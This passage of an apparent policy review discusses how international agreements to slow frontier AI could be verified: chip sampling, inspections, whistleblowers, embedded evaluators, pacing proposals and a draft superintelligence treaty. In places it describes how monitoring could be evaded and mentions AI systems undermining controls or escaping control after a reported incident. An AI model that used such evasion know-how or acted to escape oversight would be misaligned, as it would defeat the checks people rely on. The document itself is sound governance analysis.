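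Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would also look for signs of tampering. An owner who didn't want foreign inspectors in the data centre could send the sampled chips to a neutral site. Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, are a harder problem because nobody can yet reliably tell that work apart from AI training. Until someone can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

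To explain a hash, the owner produces a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would instead repeat short stretches from one saved copy to the next and compare each result with the later copy. Large clusters rarely produce exactly the same result twice, so the inspectors would need tests that distinguish this noise from forgery. Shavit presents the scheme as a design with open problems, several of which remain unsolved.

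A transcript contains everything a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues suggest checking it on a small cluster that both sides have examined and guard together. Large amounts of data could enter the cluster, but only a verdict could leave. Confidential Computing, a chip feature, does something similar inside a single chip. Each side loads encrypted material, and the chip runs only the program they have agreed on and signs the answer. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the current versions. Each government would also have to believe that the other's chip designers had left no back door.

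Cryptography could remove some of that need for trust by proving mathematically that a computation ran as claimed, without revealing its contents. These proofs are still far too slow. With one method, proving that a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) ran correctly takes about 15 minutes, and frontier models are much larger. IFP also mentions AI inspectors, which would read the secret material, give the shortest possible answer and then lose their memory of what they read. Both sides would first have to trust the inspecting AI, which is a problem because the agreement is about AI that people can't trust.

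Companies could fit other devices to their existing data centres. Network taps would copy the traffic between chips and check it against the declared work. Power meters would help inspectors estimate a site's total computing and see whether the declared jobs added up to it, though a small undeclared job could fall within the meters' margin of error. Baker and colleagues list the design of suitable taps and sensors among the problems still to be solved.

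An agreement could also limit the speed of connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less traffic. A data centre with slow connections could therefore serve customers but would be poorly suited to conventional training. Inspectors can examine cables without reading any code. The distinction between training and serving customers has become less clear, though, because models now learn partly from huge numbers of their own attempts at problems, and producing those attempts is much the same work as answering users.

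### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that governments willing to accept more intrusion can often replace them with greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes furthest by proposing "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most companies already log this material, so giving inspectors access would require no new technology. Inspectors could ask what the largest jobs were for, which would let them enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such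 as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. Inspections could expose company secrets, but the article argues that rival states can steal most of them anyway.

The proposal makes a convincing case that inspections are feasible, but it is less convincing about protecting secrets. A government that fears theft can now improve its security, but under this agreement it would have to stop trying. The United States would also lose more than China, because it would be exposing its lead while most Chinese developers already publish their weights. AI Frontiers compares the inspections to those in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. But inspectors could copy a laboratory's work after reading its code and messages, whereas counting warheads taught them little about how to build one. Whole-lab inspection is probably possible only between governments frightened enough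 to give up the race.

Whistleblowers can report any kind of violation, and programmes for them need no new technology. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 300 insiders independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 95 per cent. With 30 insiders it would be 26 per cent. Automated AI R&D would let a secret project use fewer people, which would weaken whistleblowing just as it became more important. IFP supports a US federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and California already protects some. A Chinese engineer who reported to foreign inspectors could be charged with espionage, so an international programme would need stronger protection than any national law offers. Inspectors could also interview staff regularly, but this works only if staff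 are bad at lying.

National intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other side's consent. IFP wants American agencies to use satellites, intercepted communications, informants and chip sales to learn where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it. It expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if governments make an agreement before the technical tools are ready. Their findings are hard to use in public because showing the evidence may expose the source. These agencies also steal technology, so a country they monitor can't easily tell whether they are checking compliance or stealing secrets.

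Baker and colleagues propose that states combine six layers: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch 87.5 per cent of violations. The last three layers on the list, which rely on people, are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get round the technical layers until research on those layers makes substantial progress.

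### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two American companies began trying something like whole-lab inspection, with friendly inspectors. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Before then, outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

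Anthropic placed tighter limits on evaluators until October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it cut nothing. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) then announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic says it made this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since details of compute and training could help competitors or criminals. The evaluators see those details and publish their conclusions.

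The first large test of the arrangement was METR's heavily redacted November study of AI R&D at Anthropic. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the study. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off thus appeared even though both organizations are American and Anthropic had invited METR in, and Beijing would have much less reason to take METR's word.

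OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in useful detail:

- Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
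- OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI may ask for cuts of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The ban on publishing about internal models is the most damaging of these terms, because loss of control may well begin with such a model, as it did in July. Apollo Research has more time. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

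NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates the promise to 12 September and thinks OpenAI has so far failed to keep it, but he welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators.

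Embedded evaluators can check what a company does, but they can't rule out a secret government project elsewhere. Both companies also chose their own examiners. An international version of this arrangement would need a body that could enter every frontier company, including the Chinese ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a small precedent. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies, but no Chinese developer took part.

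### A consortium to build the tools

IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. It argues that if governments wanted a reliable agreement now, they would have to use mass inspections or shut down data centres, so an agreement to slow AI might in practice stop it. Better verification tools would allow governments to agree on narrower limits.

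IFP therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead jointly with industry. The consortium would decide what inspectors must be able to check and by when, pay research teams, and advise diplomats. It would also obtain hardware for experiments, which few researchers can afford. One rack of current AI servers can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

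The plan includes a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use their compute. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team broke one. The consortium would then oversee the building of a fully verifiable data centre to show that the parts work together at an acceptable cost, while intelligence agencies look for ways to defeat the checks. IFP cites as a precedent Project Vela, in which the Pentagon developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

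The contest is the best idea in the plan, because a check that nobody has seriously attacked deserves little trust. But Vela only had to convince Americans. Chinese engineers would have to trust an AI monitoring device in their own data centres, and they are unlikely to trust one that American intelligence agencies helped to test unless they can take it apart or build their own.

### When the same capability needs less compute

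Most of these methods work best on very large training runs, but better training methods and faster chips keep making smaller runs more capable. The table assumes that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, that this requirement falls tenfold a year, and that H100 chips run at full speed. The last column applies Shavit's formula to a company with 100,000 chips, assuming the parties lower the legal ceiling as fast as the requirement falls.

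| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Power | Chips to inspect each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 12,860 | 18 megawatts | 6 |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 1,286 | 1.8 megawatts | 62 |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | 129 | 180 kilowatts | 627 |
| 3 | 10²³ | 13 | 18 kilowatts | 6,280 |

After three years, the run fits in two servers that use about as much power as six electric kettles, and no satellite would find them. If the parties instead left the ceiling at 10²⁶ operations, a company could obey it and still build a model that would have taken 10²⁹ operations to train at the start. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the training needed for the capability in this example would drop below that threshold after little more than a year.

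Tenfold a year is faster than the historical trend. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the requirement would fall 23-fold in three years, to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold would last longer than under a tenfold annual fall but would still need regular revision, perhaps through a process like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

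Distributed training makes a large run less dependent on a single large building. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. The model was tiny by frontier standards, and slow long-distance connections make such training less efficient. A chip registry would still include scattered chips, but satellites might miss them. If several companies pooled their chips, inspectors who sampled only one company's chips would see a small part of the run. Shavit proposes sampling the whole world's chips as if they had one owner, but this takes so many inspections that it suits only the largest runs.

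Old, unregistered chips matter less at the frontier as newer chips overtake them. But a stock too small to reach a given capability today may be large enough in three years, so for any fixed capability, unregistered chips become a bigger problem over time.

Shavit, and Baker and colleagues, both conclude that monitoring can oversee the most advanced AI development but can't permanently stop a given capability from spreading. It could give governments time to prepare defences first. That would help against cyberattacks, because programmers can repair software before more people get the tools to attack it. It is less reassuring about AI takeover, since nobody knows what defence would make it safe for many people to be able to build a system that escapes control. Baker and colleagues mention that governments could gain more time, in a costly way, by restricting the making of AI chips and perhaps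 the largest experiments on better training methods. Inspectors could watch chip factories fairly easily, but research on training methods would be much harder to check, because some of it needs little compute and its results are ideas.

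## Proposals to slow or forbid the development of superintelligence

The proposed rules that inspectors might one day check range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to a worldwide ban lasting decades. Supporters of slowing development mostly expect companies to keep building more powerful AI and want more time to make it safe. Those who favor a ban think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they want development to stop until someone works out how.

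### The July letter and Amodei's three steps

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed an early scheme for AI developers to slow down together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, all of them would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. The scheme needs tests that every competitor accepts.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 asks for less. Its signers request tools for pacing, not a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which sums up their reasoning as the claim that no company or country can slow down alone. In the passage that Reece (2026) quotes, they write that society may need "the option to buy time". The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just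 asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

The letter probably attracted so many signatures because it is vague. Someone who wanted to slow down next month could sign it, and so could someone who would slow down only after a catastrophe.

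Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which followed on 12 September, is more specific. It proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, so Amodei wants governments to give the second step legal support (凤凰网, *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁*, 2026).

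Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could barely act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little about alignment problems by studying them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. This is a good reason for having more time now, but it can't determine when to slow down, because researchers will be able to learn even more from next year's models.

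Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, answered within hours that "Dario is right". Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, writing that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman had been moving toward that position since July, when he said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, adds that Altman told employees the company was considering a slowdown, and that OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. President Trump soon rejected the idea. Three days later, Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since.

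### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could get longer.

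A waiting period between model generations limits how many a company can develop in a year, however fast the AI works. The maximum is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. Companies now take months over a generation, so a 14-day wait would slow them little unless automated research cut that time to a few weeks. The wait is therefore a sensible precaution against runaway self-improvement, but it doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is than the last.

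Investors don't seem to have expected much of a sacrifice. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, whatever its safety work, Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

The Institute for Progress would set no limits until there is evidence of danger. In its version of pacing, experts first specify which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or research that makes automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

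This plan is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on how AI will develop. Someone who thinks automated research will never speed AI up much expects that the threshold will never be crossed, and so expects to give up nothing. But IFP has not yet said where the thresholds should be, and it asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress were exponential. A threshold that takes a committee six months to confirm would be of little use if capabilities jumped every week.

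### The campaign for a ban

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote the statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and describe what such a prohibition could look like as a treaty.

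The campaign intensified after the Hugging Face attack. Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. On the same day, 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

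The bill is stricter than the statement, which would let development resume once its conditions were met. It is also narrower, because an American law can't stop a laboratory in Beijing. But it would apply to the three companies that make nearly all frontier models, so it would slow frontier development for at least as long as their competitors needed to catch up.

### A draft treaty, article by article

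Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the MIRI draft, with fifteen articles, is much more detailed.

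Article I forbids every party to develop superintelligence or to permit activities that materially advance towards it. Since nobody can measure closeness to superintelligence directly, Article IV sets limits on the number of operations used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty forbids training a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code and data for review beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
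- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10²³ operations is illegal.

The limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Companies could keep running these models, because the draft is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, not to take existing services away.

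Under Articles V to VII, which cover chips, each party would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Chip factories would also be monitored, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check.

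Article VIII, the most controversial part of the plan, restricts research on better general training methods, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the other limits would fail without it. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling about threefold a year, after three years 16 chips could do in 27 days what once took them two years. Scher and colleagues think the restriction is enforceable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview these staff, and governments could track where they work. This might reveal a large secret project, but probably not three people developing a promising idea.

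Under Article III, an Executive Council runs the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff may tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The vetoes weaken the inspections in Article X. A surprise visit to a suspected site requires the Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the weaker inspections by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

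Some of the draft's assumptions have become outdated in thirteen months. The draft limits the training of new models but mostly allows the use of existing ones, because in August 2025 they did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much on their own. Scher and colleagues warned that once an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more intrusive checks. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, so a treaty signed today would probably need those checks from the start.

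### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who must join | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Automated AI development, with tools still to be built | Open | Washington first, then other governments | Open | Open |
| Amodei's plan | The speed of capability growth | Each new frontier model, for the waiting period | Companies in democracies, then China if possible | Governments, with evaluators inside companies | Open |
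| IFP | The riskiest automated AI R&D | A danger threshold | US companies, with talks between governments | The US government, through incentives | When further automation is safe enough |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Immediate | Everyone | Open | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and some research | Entry into force | The United States and China, then everyone | Both powers, by inspection, sanctions and, at the limit, force | When the risks are under control, perhaps after decades |
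| Sanders bill | Superintelligence | Enactment | The United States | A new federal department | Only by repeal |

The proposals are vaguest about how the limits would end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has a record of success over several years, but under their rules the United States and China would both have to agree to end the ban. Whichever country was behind in AI could therefore keep it in force for as long as it liked. This veto protects against ending the ban too early, but it would make the leading country reluctant to sign.

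### Companies that write their own rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks evaluators without that backing would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check its client Enron. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the company employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

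Amodei answers part of this in his sequel. He wants Congress to require the evaluators, let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Such a law would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the bill has better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it. But Karpf's worry about pay would remain even if the law required evaluators, which is a strong reason to pay them with public money. The worry doesn't count against pacing itself, since Karpf calls mandatory evaluation and coordination with China potentially good ideas.

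The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a similar complaint on behalf of countries without frontier AI companies. It agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger but calls for a United Nations process in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards.

### Whether a law can define superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is nearly useless as a legal test, because a court could not be certain that an AI had this ability until the AI used it. The drafters recognize this, so they add a rule that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the treaty would ban large computations and certain research.

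The number of operations is easy to define but only loosely related to danger. A huge model that predicts the weather might exceed the limit, which is why the draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that seem safe. A small model trained by a new method might be dangerous but still legal. The Sanders bill will need its own measurable limit if courts are to apply it before harm occurs. It also needs careful wording because the White House has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general since September, and that includes chatbots, which nobody is proposing to ban.

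### Cures and growth

A ban would delay any benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would halve that number as soon as it arrived, so that each year of delay meant 30 million more deaths, and suppose a ban cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Among the 8 billion people alive today, the lower risk would save 400 million lives on average, so a ban shorter than about 13 years would save more lives than it lost. If the ban instead cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the limit would be 16 months.

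These figures are invented, and they leave out future generations, whose interests would justify a much longer ban. They also overstate the harm of the MIRI plan, which permits and encourages AI research on drugs and diagnosis as long as it doesn't make AI more capable in general. Nobody knows how much medical progress would be lost, because major cures might require a general superintelligence or might come from specialised systems. IFP's approach would sacrifice the least progress, since it tries to move resources into applications instead of leaving them idle. A ban lasting decades is hard to justify for the sake of people alive now unless the risk is high, as its proponents believe.

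### Who would catch up

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues accept much of this premise. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world. Amodei instead concludes that democracies should slow down a little while keeping advanced chips from China, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If each new generation of models added a wait of 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down too, the waits would use up a large part of a lead of three to nine months.

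A long pause is also dangerous because, if chips pile up and methods keep improving in secret, whoever breaks the agreement will start from a much stronger position than it had when the agreement began. Five years of research at the usual pace would make training 243 times as efficient. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research and allowing the Council to limit chip production. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, within that year, surrender its large clusters or make them inoperable. But North Korea kept its reactor when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is even harder to imagine the United States or China dismantling its data centres before leaving a treaty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but a government would have to be very frightened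 to install them.

### Force and the power to use it

Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. A party may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The party must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

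Scher and colleagues answer the obvious objection by saying that states already behave this way, as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 showed, and that written conditions might restrain them. Such conditions may help when a strong coalition confronts a weak state. Between nuclear powers, a promise not to retaliate is worth very little, especially if the attacker has misread the evidence. A strike would also be difficult to justify under the UN Charter, which permits self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but training an AI model is neither.

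The draft would also concentrate power in two governments, which could amend the treaty for everyone by agreement between themselves, monitor researchers and decide who gets advanced chips. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison assumes somebody would otherwise build superintelligence and keep control of it. If so, a council of two states would concentrate power less, but most other countries would reasonably ask for a larger role than being invited to its meetings.

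### Legal routes open to states

States can begin the urgent legal work that Koh and Walton call for without waiting for a universal treaty, because existing law gives them a modest starting point. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed 44 British sailors, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. By analogy, a government that knows a laboratory on its territory has lost control of its AI agents may have a duty to warn the countries at risk. The court can rarely enforce such a duty against the United States and China, the states that matter most, because neither accepts its general jurisdiction.

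The United States and China could also pass matching national laws, each taking effect only when the other's does. This would need no new institution, and each legislature could repeal its law if the other side cheated. The laws would cover most of the world's frontier AI development, but the two countries would have to rely on pressure and persuasion to restrict the rest.

The UN Security Council could extend the limits to every country. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. President Bush had asked for the resolution seven months earlier, and it bound all UN members without ratification. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling for AI training, and Russia, Britain and France did not veto it, the Council could impose it worldwide with a single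 vote. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world, and they would object more strongly to limits on a technology they hoped would make them rich.

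## Joint research on AI safety between rival states

Governments that refuse any limit on AI might still study its dangers together, since they can share findings without switching off any chips. Rival states could run a joint laboratory, agree on how to test models, publish a common assessment of the risks, or share particular safety techniques. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collaboration, in which the parties work together, from coordination, in which they agree on aims and then work separately. Nearly all cooperation on AI safety between the American and Chinese governments so far has been coordination.

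### A CERN for AI

Supporters of a joint laboratory usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics centre near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. Chatham House says that leading scientists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied for CERN as a way to rebuild European science after the Second World War.

The name "CERN for AI" covers very different plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a laboratory that trains frontier models, one that applies AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and one that studies how to understand and control AI. A comment on the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which argues for an inspectorate like the IAEA instead, cites a count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that name. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports the idea but thinks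 its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and governments.

Any plan for a joint AI laboratory has to deal with secrecy. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Its members could accept this easily because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be used to build weapons. A frontier AI laboratory that published everything would let any government or criminal use its models, but if it kept secrets, its members would have to decide who could see the weights.

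One option is to limit joint research to allies. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint, proposes starting with EU countries, their close neighbours and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada. This might help Europe catch up, but it would not reassure the United States about China. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, described a broader hope. He said it had always been his dream that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near (reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

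ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, comes closest to a laboratory that rivals share, since the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Gorbachev proposed the project to Reagan at their 1985 summit in Geneva. The partners signed its founding agreement in 2006, and by 2024 they expected it to start operating in 2034. Bucknall and colleagues put the delay at nine years and note that private fusion companies may reach its goals first. The International Space Station has a better record, and Americans and Russians went on running it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A joint AI laboratory would carry a risk that the station does not, because a partner could copy its work and take it home.

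### Common tests, without China

Governments have made more progress with testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links public institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. About a year later, its members dropped "safety" from the name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

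The network has published three joint tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first, in which American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three standard benchmarks, including a set of school arithmetic problems. The teams met weekly and recorded every choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, to see how these choices changed the scores. The exercise exposed no secrets, because Meta had already published the weights and the questions were public, but it also revealed little about loss of control.

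The second, in early 2025, covered cybersecurity and whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on that exercise, says the aim was to find problems in the methods rather than to measure the models. One problem was that automated judges, which are models that grade other models, were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The United States did not take part.

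*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three tests. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them. As far as the records show, neither Kenya nor Canada ran a model in any published exercise. China would be unlikely to accept Kenya's role, and American companies would probably not let a Chinese institute take Singapore's role if the models were unreleased.

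China has never belonged to the network. Meinhardt and Webster, in *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, describe how China was left out at the start and later set up a body that could seek membership, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and did not seem equipped to test models itself, although some of its member institutions do. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat. If CnAISDA joined the international network, it could represent China there but could not, at first, test models itself. IFP recommends that the network work with China's institute on guidelines for managing risk and on verification techniques. This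 is a sensible place to start, because countries can write guidelines together without giving each other access to their models.

### Assessments that both sides can sign

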